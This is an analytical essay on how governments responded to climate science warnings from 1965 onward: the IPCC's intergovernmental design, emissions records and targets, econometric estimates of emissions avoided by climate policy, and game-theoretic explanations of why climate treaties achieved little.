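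Elsewhere in the report, the wider panel suggested special taxes on polluters, as Climate Files' *1965 President's Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* notes. Revelle's group had called carbon dioxide "the invisible pollutant", so an official could have combined the two ideas into a carbon tax, but the group did not do so in its conclusions. Johnson asked his departments to consider the report's recommendations and tell him how to proceed. A year later, a National Academy of Sciences panel told the government that it saw no cause for dire warnings, though the carbon dioxide build-up needed watching.

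The fairest date for judging officials may be 1965, when the warning came with a request for research. A president who followed all the advice on carbon dioxide would have paid for measurements, computer models and experiments with reflecting particles, and American emissions would still have kept rising.

### What later assessments asked for

Well into the 1980s, scientists kept asking mainly for research. In 1977 a National Academy panel, again chaired by Revelle, said that the world might warm by 6°C by the middle of the 21st century. The panel recommended "a lively sense of urgency" in studying the problem but no change in energy policy, because its members thought climate predictions were too unreliable to justify one.

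The Charney report of 1979 judged that the computer models were good enough to rely on, and estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause about 3°C of warming, with a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The panel also said the oceans would hide the warming for a time, so "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

In October 1983 officials received two assessments within three days of each other. The EPA wrote that substantial warming might come sooner than most people would like to believe, and that only a ban on coal would delay it, which seemed politically and economically out of the question. The National Academy found "reason for concern, but not panic", and mainly recommended monitoring and further study. The science in the two reports was mostly the same. Politicians who wanted to do nothing could cite the Academy to argue that there was time, or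 the EPA to argue that nothing practical would work.

At Villach in 1985, scientists from 29 countries concluded that methane and other gases would together warm the world about as much as carbon dioxide, so the expected changes would come about twice as fast. Three years before the IPCC was founded, they suggested that governments consider a global convention, an unusually direct request from an international group of climate scientists.

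For most of these thirty years, scientists advised governments to find out more, and governments paid for some of that research, though less than the scientists wanted. The usual complaint that politicians ignored the advice is therefore only partly fair. In 1975 an Academy committee asked the government to double its climate research budget and then double it again by 1980, to as much as $80 million a year. By the estimate in the table, the Reagan administration spent less than $50 million on global warming, although that figure covers a narrower range of work. One scientist recalled telling an official in about 1979 that problems might develop in fifty years, and being told to come back in forty-nine.

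### Whether anyone limited carbon dioxide

No American law or regulation limited carbon dioxide before 1988. In the 1970s nobody of consequence proposed one, according to the American Institute of Physics, and scientific bodies advised that it would be premature. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, who had served on Johnson's advisory committee, was an early exception. In 1979 he openly advocated taxes on carbon emissions while briefing officials in Washington.

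Jimmy Carter's administration debated whether to tax carbon or to increase subsidies for oil and coal. It had already committed to producing more coal and synthetic fuel, and revolution had just cut off Iran's oil exports. Officials also worried that alarming statements might panic the public, so they said little and waited for further studies. Hecht and Tirpak credit Carter with fully recognising the importance of climate change for energy policy, but his policy showed little sign of it, since synthetic fuels emit more carbon dioxide than the ordinary fuels they replace. Congress took up the subject again in 1987, and by early 1988 a carbon tax was under serious study, but it went no further.

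It is harder to be certain about every other country, but neither history mentions a binding limit on carbon dioxide before June 1988. Such a limit would have come before the Toronto conference that month, when a group of prestigious scientists first asked governments for specific targets. It would also have come before September 1988, when Thatcher became, in AIP's account, the first major world leader to take a determined position on global warming.

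Governments did adopt policies in these years that affected greenhouse gases, for other reasons.

- *Oil security.* Carter put solar water heaters on the White House roof to promote a move away from "our crippling dependence on foreign oil". The same worry led his administration to promote coal, which was worse for the climate.
- *Nuclear power.* Reactors emit hardly any greenhouse gas, and their supporters sometimes said so from the 1950s onwards. The American case for building them rested mostly on energy supply.
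- *Air pollution.* The Clean Air Act of 1970 and a European agreement of 1979 on sulphur emissions dealt with smog and acid rain.
- *The ozone layer.* In 1977, ten years before the Montreal Protocol, Congress restricted some of the same chemicals in spray cans.

The warning about carbon dioxide gave nuclear and solar power a little extra support, though it is impossible to say exactly how much. But none of these policies needed the warning, so they do not count as a response to the climate scientists. They are evidence that governments could impose costs on industry to protect the air when the danger was immediate or the substitutes were cheap.

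### Why governments took control of the assessment

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian biologist who directed the UN Environment Programme, had just seen the ozone convention through and wanted to go straight from the Villach conference to a climate treaty. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) traces two results of his campaign.

The first was the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which the UN Environment Programme, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up in July 1986. Each organisation named two experts. Bert Bolin, one of the six, recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". It used money from a private foundation to sponsor two workshops in 1987, where participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that this proposal did not come from the official group and that the science behind it was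 weak. He also argues that deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgement, which scientists were not qualified to make for everyone else.

The second result began with a letter from Tolba to George Shultz, the US secretary of state, urging the United States to act. American agencies discussed the letter during 1986 but could not agree. The EPA and the State Department favoured an international convention. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because "it was not prepared by government officials" (Hecht and Tirpak, quoted in Skodvin). As a compromise, the agencies recommended an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. In May 1987 the WMO's executive council adopted a resolution in favour of such a mechanism, and the UN Environment Programme welcomed it soon after.

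That was a year before the heat wave and Hansen's testimony, so public alarm cannot explain the decision to create the IPCC, even though the IPCC was set up in the same year that alarm spread. A few officials and scientists had settled the panel's basic design when about half of Americans had not yet heard of the problem.

The United States supported an intergovernmental panel partly because it wanted control. Conservatives in the Reagan administration distrusted the independent scientists who had been driving the issue and expected them to make more environmentalist pronouncements if left alone, so they preferred a body whose members governments would appoint. Skodvin adds that in 1988 there was no political forum for discussing action on climate, so the panel also gave the United States some control over that discussion. An American chaired the working group on responses during the panel's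 first two years. The United States reportedly used the position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent.

Delay was one motive for creating the IPCC. The American Institute of Physics reports that the administration's sceptics feared a climate version of the Montreal Protocol, with mandatory targets, and welcomed a long scientific process that would put off demands for one. Their opponents inside the government, who wanted a treaty, accepted the same process because they expected a thorough assessment to create irresistible political pressure. They also thought that nothing practical would happen until officials took part. Hecht and Tirpak, writing from inside the EPA, count the founding of the IPCC as a success for the alliance between their agency and the State Department.

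In the mid-1980s Schneider asked Bolin whether another assessment was worth the effort. Bolin answered that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had played no part, and asked, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" His point was a good one, but the experience at Villach suggests that wide representation was not enough by itself. Scientists from rich and poor countries had taken part there, and the Department of Energy still dismissed their report because they were not officials, an excuse it lost once governments were members of the panel.

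Jean Ripert, the diplomat who chaired the negotiations for the climate convention, thought the panel's intergovernmental design had worked. He told Agrawala that it was largely responsible for "educating many government bureaucrats about the problem", which made them more willing to negotiate. This is one participant's opinion, but few people were better placed to watch officials change their minds.

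The panel also had little time in which to cause delay, because governments opened negotiations on a convention in 1991 and signed it the following year. Without the panel they might have started two or three years sooner, but they would still have faced an American government that opposed binding targets. Hecht and Tirpak write that the United States later rejected targets largely because of their projected economic cost, and starting sooner would not have removed that objection. The panel probably caused some delay, but it is unlikely to have prevented a strong treaty.

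### The level reached by the end of 1988

Some politicians were beginning to make promises. In 1988 George H. W. Bush said he would use the "White House effect" against the greenhouse effect, but he was still only a candidate for president. The target set at the Toronto meeting bound no government, and most countries had sent fairly junior people.

By 1988 the warning had therefore reached the third level, official assessment. American scientists had been assessing the problem for their own government since 1965, and the world's governments had now agreed to assess it together through a panel, which would publish its first report in 1990. Governments had barely begun to make stated commitments, and as far as the record shows, no tax or limit adopted because of carbon dioxide was yet in force anywhere.

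## What happened to emissions, and what would have happened without climate policy

Burning fossil fuels and making cement released about 8 GtCO2 in 1957 and about 22 GtCO2 in 1988, when governments founded the IPCC. The Global Carbon Project expects 38.2 GtCO2 for 2026. Yearly emissions rose by about 14 GtCO2 in the first thirty-one years and about 16 GtCO2 in the next thirty-eight, but the growth rate fell from about 3.3% a year to about 1.5%. Whether governments reached the sixth level of response, a change in the outcome, depends on how much of that slowdown climate policy caused.

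### The record since 1957

| Year | Fossil emissions (GtCO2) | Carbon dioxide in the air (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 8 | 315 (in 1958) |
| 1960 | 9 | 317 |
| 1988 | 22 | 351 |
| 2000 | 25 | 370 |
| 2010 | 33 | 390 |
| 2026 (projected) | 38.2 | 427.7 |

People have emitted more fossil carbon dioxide since 1988 than in all the years before it, as a rough sum shows.

- Up to 1959: about 360 GtCO2, on Gilbert Plass's estimate.
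- 1960 to 1988: 29 years at an average of about 15.5 GtCO2, or 450 GtCO2.
- 1989 to 2026: 38 years at an average of about 30 GtCO2, or 1,140 GtCO2.

The share emitted since 1988 is 1,140 ÷ 1,950, or 58%. The true share is probably nearer 60%, because the averages assume that emissions rose in a straight line within each period, and modern estimates for the years before 1960 are lower than Plass's. Similarly, people have added 150 ppm of carbon dioxide to the pre-industrial concentration of about 278 ppm, and about 77 ppm of that came after 1988.

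Emissions have dipped before, each time because of a crisis. CSIRO's *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026), a summary of the same data by Australia's national science agency, marks the oil crises of the mid-1970s and about 1980, the break-up of the Soviet Union (a fall of 3.3%), the financial crisis of 2009 (1.5%) and the Covid-19 pandemic (5.7%). Emissions rose again after each one and generally reached new highs.

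The 0.4% fall expected in 2026, after the conflict with Iran, fits the pattern. Emissions from oil are expected to fall by 1.9% and those from coal to rise by 0.6%. Higher prices seem to have caused most of the fall. In India, where the government fixes the price of petrol and diesel, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz did not reduce emissions from road transport, and the country's total is expected to grow by 4.4%. Glen Peters, a Global Carbon Project researcher, says that a fall in a single year does not mean emissions have peaked unless structural change is behind it.

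Total CO2 emissions will probably rise in 2026 even if fossil emissions fall, because dry El Niño weather has brought more peat fires and forest damage to South-East Asia. The Global Carbon Project estimates the total at 43.3 GtCO2, up from 42.8 in 2025.

### Promises and results

Since 1988 scientists and governments have set four main goals for emissions or warming.

| Goal | What it asked for | What happened |
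|---|---|---|
| Toronto conference, 1988 | World carbon dioxide emissions about 20% below the 1988 level by 2005; bound nobody | Emissions rose by more than a third |
| UNFCCC, 1992 | Industrialised countries to aim to bring emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000; not binding | Met by the group as a whole, mainly because the economies of the former Soviet bloc collapsed; American emissions rose by more than a tenth |
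| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding cuts for industrialised countries, averaging 5% below 1990 over 2008–2012 | The countries that stayed in complied, some by buying credits; the United States never ratified and Canada withdrew; world fossil emissions in 2012 were about half as high again as in 1990 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Warming well below 2°C, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C | On course for 2.8°C under current policies; fossil emissions higher than in 2015 |

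The countries concerned appear to have met the goals of 1992 and 1997. But the goals did little to reduce global emissions, because they covered only part of the total and the Soviet collapse had already produced much of the cut. Kyoto probably still had some effect. The economist Nada Maamoun estimates that it lowered emissions by 1.3 GtCO2 a year across 39 countries between 2005 and 2012, or about 4% of world fossil emissions at the time.

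The Toronto goal gives some idea of how much the delay added to emissions. Suppose the world had cut fossil emissions steadily from 22 GtCO2 in 1988 to 17.6 in 2005 and then held them there. It would have emitted about 700 GtCO2 between 1989 and 2026 instead of 1,140. On the CSIRO figures, people can now emit another 150 GtCO2 before the chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C drops under 50%, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. With the Toronto cut, they would have about 590 GtCO2 left and would be emitting about half as much each year, so it would last roughly twenty-six years.

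The Paris Agreement has a different weakness, which is that each country chooses its own pledge. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog's reprint of the UN Environment Programme's latest summary, greenhouse gas emissions in 2035 will be 11–15% lower than in 2025 if countries carry out their new pledges in full. Keeping warming below 2°C would take a cut of about 24%, and returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century, after exceeding it for some decades, would take 45%.

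That return would also require people to remove roughly 320 GtCO2 from the air by 2100. Present methods other than planting trees remove less CO2 in a year than fossil fuels emit in thirty minutes.

### Where emissions have slowed or fallen

Growth in total carbon dioxide emissions slowed from 1.7% a year in the decade to 2015 to 0.3% a year afterwards. If it had continued at 1.7%, the world would have emitted about 49 billion tonnes in 2025, some 6 billion more than it did.

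Policy does not account for all of the 6 billion tonnes. In the earlier decade China was building steelworks, cement plants and coal-fired power stations at a pace it could not have kept up, so emissions growth would probably have slowed anyway. The slowdown is also less marked when methane and the other greenhouse gases are included. On that measure, growth averaged 1.7% a year over 1990–2015 and has averaged 0.8% since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The UN Environment Programme considers it too soon to conclude that emissions have plateaued.

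CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew over 2016–2025 while their fossil emissions fell significantly, up from 22 in the decade before. Together they produce 26% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide. Across all greenhouse gases, 63 countries cut their yearly emissions over the past decade by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion, four times as much.

A country's emissions can fall because of a carbon tax, cheap gas or closed factories, and telling these apart takes a counterfactual.

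### How to estimate a world without climate policy

*Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026) counts 3,917 policies that 43 countries adopted between 2000 and 2022, taken from a database kept by the International Energy Agency (IEA). The countries are the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, plus Brazil, Russia, India, Indonesia, China and South Africa. Together they emit about four fifths of the world's fossil carbon dioxide. A carbon tax and an information campaign each count as one policy.

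They then asked whether a country's emission intensity, the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of economic output, fell faster as its policies accumulated. In simplified form, their equation is:

ln(emission intensity) = constant + b × number of policies + controls + country effect + year effect + error

Taking the logarithm (ln) lets us read b as a percentage change. The controls include income per head, the share of services in the economy, imports and unusual temperatures. The country effect absorbs whatever stays the same about a country, such as a cold climate or large coal reserves, and the year effect absorbs whatever affects every country at once, such as a world recession. Economists call this a fixed-effects regression. With these factors accounted for, b measures whether countries that added policies faster than the others also reduced their intensity faster.

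The estimate of b was −0.000554, which means that each extra policy goes with an emission intensity about 0.055% lower. Twenty extra policies go with a reduction of about 1.1%. To get the counterfactual, Arvanitopoulos and colleagues set the number of policies to zero and left everything else as it was:

emissions without policy = actual emissions × e^(0.000554 × number of policies)

China, for example, had adopted about 245 policies by 2022, so the formula makes its emissions 14.5% higher without them.

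The estimates for all 43 countries add up to 27.5 GtCO2 avoided between 2000 and 2022, including 3.1 GtCO2 in 2022. The amount avoided in 2022 equals roughly 8% of that year's world fossil emissions, which were about 37 GtCO2, and about 10% of the 43 countries' emissions.

This is the best evidence that governments changed the outcome, but the change is small. The 27.5 GtCO2 avoided over twenty-three years is less than nine months of fossil emissions at today's rate. The concentration of CO2 in the air rose by nearly 60 ppm between 2000 and 2026. Without those policies it would be about 1.8 ppm higher, since about half of what people emit stays in the air.

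The estimate is also imprecise. Even if the method is sound, the standard error on b means that the saving in 2022 could plausibly be anywhere between about 1.2 and 5 GtCO2. About three quarters of the saving comes from China and the United States. Applied to each country's 2022 emissions, the formula gives savings of about 1.6 GtCO2 for China and 0.8 for the United States. The United States had adopted the most policies, 289, and by the same formula its emissions would have been 17% higher without them.

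The total therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a Chinese policy has the same percentage effect on emissions as an Estonian one. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues repeated the regression without China and got much the same result. That is reassuring about the average effect elsewhere, but it is not evidence about China, whose emissions were still rising in absolute terms.

### Targets, ministries and international bodies

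The same study tested whether policies accomplish more in countries with certain targets and organisations, which bears directly on whether building institutions is worthwhile.

Each extra policy was associated with the largest fall in intensity in countries with an absolute target, about 0.15%, or nearly three times the average. An absolute target is a cut measured from a fixed year, and nearly all those tested used 1990, the Kyoto baseline. The effect was smaller in countries with targets set relative to economic growth or to a forecast. Among IEA members the fall was about 0.11% per policy, twice the average, and results were similar for members of the Clean Energy Ministerial, a forum that promotes clean technology.

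Arvanitopoulos and colleagues list dedicated energy or climate ministries among the things that make policy more effective, but their coefficients don't fit that claim well. In their model, each extra policy goes with a fall in emission intensity of about 0.025% in countries with such a ministry, compared with 0.11% in countries without one. Ministries go with lower emission intensity in countries with few policies. With no policies, a country with a ministry would have an intensity about 4.6% lower than one without, but this advantage disappears at about 56 policies.

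None of these results shows that a target or an organisation reduces emissions. A government that already wants to cut emissions is more likely to accept a demanding target, create a ministry and pass effective laws, and the regression cannot fully separate the effects of that motivation and the target. The 1990 baseline also suited countries whose heavy industry had shrunk since then. Most IEA members joined long before 2000, so membership partly identifies countries that were already rich.

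Arvanitopoulos and colleagues accept that their model cannot establish causes, and they warn against reading too much into the membership results. But they argue that the policies came before the cuts, partly because counting only policies at least three years old gives a slightly larger effect. That would be hard to explain if governments were passing laws because emissions were already falling.

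The method cannot detect any effect of the IPCC or the UNFCCC, because almost every country belonged to both throughout the period. If the IPCC's reports persuaded governments everywhere to act a little sooner, the improvement would appear in the year effects, mixed with the influence of recessions and world fuel prices, and in the number of policies each government adopted. The study also could not measure the effect of independent national advisory bodies, such as Britain's Climate Change Committee, which resemble an assessment body like the IPCC, because they were too rare.

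### Why another study found much smaller savings

Stechemesser et al. (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, examined 1,500 policies that 41 countries introduced between 1998 and 2022. They found 63 successful interventions, which together cut emissions by 0.6 to 1.8 GtCO2. The later study's figure of 27.5 GtCO2 is at least fifteen times as large, for a similar set of countries over a similar period.

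The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research led the work, with researchers at Oxford, the University of Victoria and the OECD. Ebba Mark, a team member, told Energy Monitor that evaluators normally start with a particular policy and test whether it had an effect. Her group started with emissions. They took a standard model that predicts emissions from factors such as population, and used a machine-learning algorithm to help select the version that fitted best. This let them find sudden drops in a sector's emissions that the usual causes could not explain. They then looked for policies that governments had introduced or tightened in the two years before each drop.

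The estimates of effect size come from a version of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one place with the change in similar places over the same period. If power-station emissions fell by 20% in a country with a new carbon price and by 5% in comparable countries without one, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 15 percentage points.

This is stronger evidence of cause than a fixed-effects regression gives, because a sharp fall in one sector of one country just after a new tax is hard to explain any other way. But the method detects only policies that work quickly and on a large scale. It would miss a building code that lowered a sector's emissions by 0.5% a year, even though the total cut would be almost 10% after twenty years. The count of 63 successful interventions therefore doesn't mean that only 63 of the 1,500 policies worked. It leaves out slow successes,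 and some of the interventions combined several policies.

Arvanitopoulos and colleagues give this explanation for the gap between the two studies, and it probably accounts for most of the difference. The 0.6–1.8 GtCO2 estimate is best treated as a well-supported minimum. The 27.5 GtCO2 estimate includes gradual effects that the other method leaves out, but it is less certain that policy caused them.

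Most other estimates are closer to the larger figure. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues collected global estimates ranging from 2 to 7 GtCO2 a year by 2020. Samuel Fankhauser and Shaikh Eskander had earlier used almost the same regression on 133 countries, but they counted 1,092 climate laws instead of every kind of policy. Their estimates reach 5.9 GtCO2 a year. So the estimate depends a good deal on what a researcher counts as a policy. Even 7 GtCO2 would be less than a fifth of fossil emissions.

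### What hundreds of smaller studies found

Most studies of climate policy examine a single measure, such as a carbon tax or a fuel standard, in one place. *The effects of climate policies on emissions*, an OECD review, covered 187 such studies, which contain about 450 estimates. The median estimate was a reduction in emissions of about 5% a year compared with no policy, though the estimates varied widely.

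Limited coverage partly explains why that seems inconsistent with a worldwide saving of 8% after two decades. A measure that cuts emissions by 5% in a sector producing a tenth of a country's emissions lowers the national total by 0.5%. Which policies get studied may also matter. The OECD's *What works?* (2025) describes the evidence as patchy, with a few prominent policies studied extensively and many others hardly at all. If researchers prefer policies that seem likely to have had an effect, the median effect across studies will be larger than the median effect across all policies.

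A follow-up from May 2026, *What makes climate change mitigation policies work?*, pooled 336 estimates from 121 studies. It found that taxes, regulations and information schemes were about equally effective, whereas Arvanitopoulos and colleagues found stronger effects for economic measures than for regulatory or voluntary ones. Policies worked better when they were technology-neutral, rewarding any cut in emissions rather than prescribing a particular machine or fuel. Transport policies were less effective than those in other sectors, and the effect of carbon taxes grew over time.

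Income per head, oil prices, exposure to trade and the rule of law explained little of the variation. The same meta-analysis therefore suggests that factors missing from its data matter, such as how strictly a government enforces a policy and how capable its officials are. This is plausible, but it is an inference from what the measured factors failed to explain. If it is right, the number of policies is a poor measure of how much a government is doing, which is another reason for caution about an estimate that treats all 3,917 policies as equal.

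### What the estimates leave out

Solar panels are far cheaper than they were in 2000, partly because of policy. Germany, and later China, subsidized solar power generously while it was still expensive, and manufacturers responded by building larger factories and learning to make panels for less. People in countries with hardly any climate policy can now buy the cheaper panels too. A fixed-effects regression absorbs a price fall shared by all countries into its year effects, so its estimate of the effect of policy leaves out the German and Chinese subsidies' contribution to that fall. For this reason alone, the true effect of policy could be considerably larger than 3.1 GtCO2 a year.

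How much larger emissions would have been without climate policy depends on how cheap solar power would have become without subsidies, which nobody knows. The technology was improving before 2000, and manufacturers had reasons besides subsidies to cut costs. The emissions at stake are now large. CSIRO reports that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 GtCO2 of additional emissions in 2026, and the Global Carbon Project attributes half of the emissions avoided by renewable energy and electric vehicles to China.

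Other omissions make policy look more effective than it was. If a steelworks closes in a country with strict rules and another opens in a country without them, emissions fall in the first country and rise in the second. Economists call this carbon leakage. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues allow for it by including imports as a share of the economy, but that measure doesn't distinguish between a tonne of steel and a software licence of the same value. The OECD's *Do climate policies deliver?* (2026), which announced a discussion held in May, still listed leakage as an open question.

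Arvanitopoulos and colleagues' count of policies also never goes down, because the database does not record repeals. Repeals were rare up to 2022, and they expect the error to be small. It would matter more in a study of later years. Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* reports that President Trump has since rolled back clean energy policies in the United States, which has the longest list of policies of any country.

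Some of the 3,917 policies would exist even without the climate warnings, so the warnings account for less than the full 3.1 GtCO2. Many of the policies promote energy efficiency or home-grown power, and a government might have adopted them to save money on imported fuel. China's 2006 energy efficiency targets and the American energy laws of 2005 fit that description at least in part.

Warnings can also reduce emissions without any law, for instance by persuading an engineer to work on batteries or a bank to stop lending to coal mines. They helped create the demand for the German subsidies. No study has estimated what emissions would have been if scientists had never warned about climate change, and it is hard to see how one could, since every country heard the warnings, which leaves none to compare against.

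### How projected warming has changed

An old forecast offers another kind of counterfactual because it shows what people expected before later policies and technologies existed. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, projected warming for this century was 3–3.5°C, according to *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, an article about the UN Environment Programme's 2025 report in the Vietnamese environment magazine Tạp chí Môi trường. The most recent reports give the following figures.

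| Emissions Gap Report | If current policies continue | If countries carry out their pledges in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Projected warming under current policies has fallen by 0.2°C to 0.7°C since 2015. That is a substantial improvement, although some of it comes from changes in method. The University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), a summary of that year's findings, attributes 0.1°C of the drop between 2024 and 2025 to such changes.

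The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026) gives two reasons why the outlook worsened in the latest report: the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and revised estimates of past emissions. The pledges countries submitted during the year barely changed the projection. If countries also met their separate promises to reach net zero, removing as much greenhouse gas as they emit, projected warming would be 2.1°C. Those promises are the easiest to make because most fall due decades from now.

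The avoided emissions measured so far explain only part of the improvement since 2015. The UN Environment Programme calculates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level, about 200 GtCO2, add around 0.1°C to peak warming. At that rate, the 27.5 GtCO2 avoided up to 2022 lowered peak warming by little more than 0.01°C. If the same policies kept avoiding 3.1 GtCO2 every year until 2100, they would avoid about 240 GtCO2 more, or 0.12°C of warming.

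The rest of the fall must come from savings that grow as policies tighten, from cheaper technology, or from forecasts that were too pessimistic. There is some evidence for each. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts made at the time of the Paris Agreement, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago. Governments' share of the credit for this depends largely on how much of the fall in solar prices their subsidies caused.

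## Why climate institutions did not bring emissions down

By most estimates, climate policy has made fossil emissions 5 to 20 percent lower than they would otherwise be, a modest reduction after thirty-eight years of reports, conferences and treaties. Scholars have blamed the design of the climate institutions, the difficulty of enforcing any treaty between states, scientists' faith in research, and the power of fossil fuel producers together with the cost of replacing their fuels. These explanations can all be partly true. The treaty protecting the ozone layer makes them easier to weigh, because it worked and many of the same governments negotiated it at about the same time.

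### Bodies designed not to act

Governments sometimes deliberately create bodies whose mandates exclude making or carrying out policy. Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada, calls these bodies "empty institutions" in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2019). He took part in twenty-one rounds of negotiations over ten years and interviewed diplomats, policymakers and observers.

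One of his cases is the UN Commission on Sustainable Development, which governments set up after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio to follow up on the promises they made there. Another is the UN Forum on Forests, which they founded in 2000 after failing for years to agree on a forest treaty. The third is the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, a short political statement that a few leaders drafted in the last hours of a climate conference. The full conference "took note" of the accord without adopting it.

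Dimitrov argues that such empty institutions hide the failure of negotiations and act as decoys. He told the Ecopolitics Podcast that a government under pressure to make policy can point to one and reply that it has "already established something". *Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov 2005), an earlier study of forest politics, argues that one reason governments keep them going is that they feel obliged to stay in multilateral talks even after the talks have failed.

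Observing negotiations and interviewing diplomats is a good way to learn what negotiators intended, but it gives much weaker evidence of what difference the forest forum made. If governments founded the forum because they did not want a treaty, they might not have signed one without it either. The decoy argument requires that there was real pressure for a treaty and that the forum relieved it, and nobody can rerun the talks without the forum to check.

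The accord, the only climate case of the three, did not stay empty. Later agreements, including the Paris Agreement, adopted its 2°C aim, its list of national pledges and its promise of money for poorer countries. It is unclear whether such non-binding aims change what governments do. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) notes that few studies have tested this for environmental treaties.

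Dimitrov's cases do not include Kyoto, Paris or the IPCC, but other writers have applied his term much more broadly. The Cairo Review's *COP27* applies it to the whole series of annual climate conferences (COPs). That goes too far, because one of those conferences adopted Kyoto's binding targets. The IPCC does fit the definition, and some American officials had backed it hoping for delay, but it did not take the place of a treaty.

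### Treaties that nobody can enforce

Even the climate treaties that had some force achieved little, and economists have an explanation that doesn't assume bad faith. No authority above states can make a country join a treaty or stop it from leaving. Scott Barrett (1994) asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* what a treaty can achieve if every member must find it worthwhile to stay.

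A simplified version of the problem has ten countries, each of which either cuts its emissions or doesn't. A cut costs the country that makes it 1.5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. If k countries cut:

each country that cuts gets k − 1.5

each country that does not cut gets k

| Countries that cut | Each of them gets | Each other country gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
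| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 25.5 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 9 | 76.5 |
| 10 | 8.5 | – | 85 |

The ten countries together gain the most, 85 in total, if they all cut emissions. But a country that cuts alone loses 0.5, so without a treaty none of them cuts. If two countries sign a treaty to cut, each gains 0.5. Neither then leaves, because the other would lose by cutting alone and would stop too, and both would end up with nothing.

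With three members, each gets 1.5. If one leaves, the other two still gain by cutting, and the country that left gets 2, so it leaves. For the same reason, a third country won't join a treaty of two. Members of every larger treaty also gain by leaving. When all ten countries have signed, each gets 8.5 but could get 9 by leaving. The only stable treaty has two members, and it yields 17 in total out of a possible 85.

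With 190 countries and the same costs and benefits, the stable treaty still has two members and captures about 1% of the possible gain. Barrett likewise concluded from two more elaborate models that treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

The outcome depends heavily on the cost of a cut. If a cut costs 5.5, the stable treaty has six members and yields 27 out of a possible 45, so more countries take part but there is less to gain. If a cut costs less than 1, every country makes it without a treaty.

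A treaty can attract members by requiring little of them, so the fact that nearly every country has joined the climate convention does not necessarily contradict the model. Some scholars had noticed that states nearly always obey their treaties and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may obey because their treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. They called the size of this extra requirement the depth of cooperation, and argued that deep treaties need real penalties.

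Kyoto was a shallow agreement, since the Soviet collapse had already made much of the required cut. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period or leaving the protocol. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated that the cuts should benefit the world as a whole by more than they cost if countries made them cheaply, but he warned that the protocol might not deliver the reductions it promised. The American rejection in 2001 and Canada's withdrawal a decade later supported his warning.

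The model is too pessimistic in implying that no country will cut emissions alone. In 2008 Britain set itself a legally binding target that went well beyond what Kyoto required. Governments have their own reasons to burn less fuel, such as cleaner air, lower import bills and voters who care about the climate. Even a shallow treaty can have some effect, since Kyoto probably lowered world emissions by a few percent while it was in force.

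Penalties can change the result. Suppose each member of the treaty restricts trade with outsiders, which lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.1 for every member. With six members, a country outside gets 6 − 0.6 = 5.4, and by joining it would get 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. The remaining four therefore join, and once all ten are in, none gains by leaving. But it is hard to get to six members and to make the threat believable. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate for something as widespread as carbon dioxide. He proposes splitting the problem into separate, linked agreements, for instance on individual gases.

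Governments can also use trade threats to prevent cooperation. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries that supported a plan to cut emissions from shipping, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American withdrawal from climate bodies. Governments then failed to reach consensus and postponed the plan.

### Relying on more research

The historian Joshua Howe puts part of the blame on scientists and their allies. In *Behind the Curve* (2014), he argues that they expected better knowledge to lead to action more or less by itself, so they put most of their effort into research and consensus reports. This turned a political argument into a scientific one, in which opponents could always ask for more certainty. The title refers to Keeling's record of carbon dioxide in the air, which kept rising as the science improved.

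Howe's account fits the years before 1985, when American scientific panels mostly asked for more research, better than it fits the later years. At Toronto in 1988, experts asked for a specific cut in emissions, and governments didn't make it. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not poorer ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Neither objection was about the science. The vote supports Howe's view that more science was not enough, but it doesn't show that scientists would have got further by another route.

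Glavovic, Smith and White (2021) argue in *The tragedy of climate change science* that governments have broken a contract between science and society, under which the public pays for research and governments act on it. They contrast climate change with Covid-19, where governments took radical steps based on science that was only just emerging.

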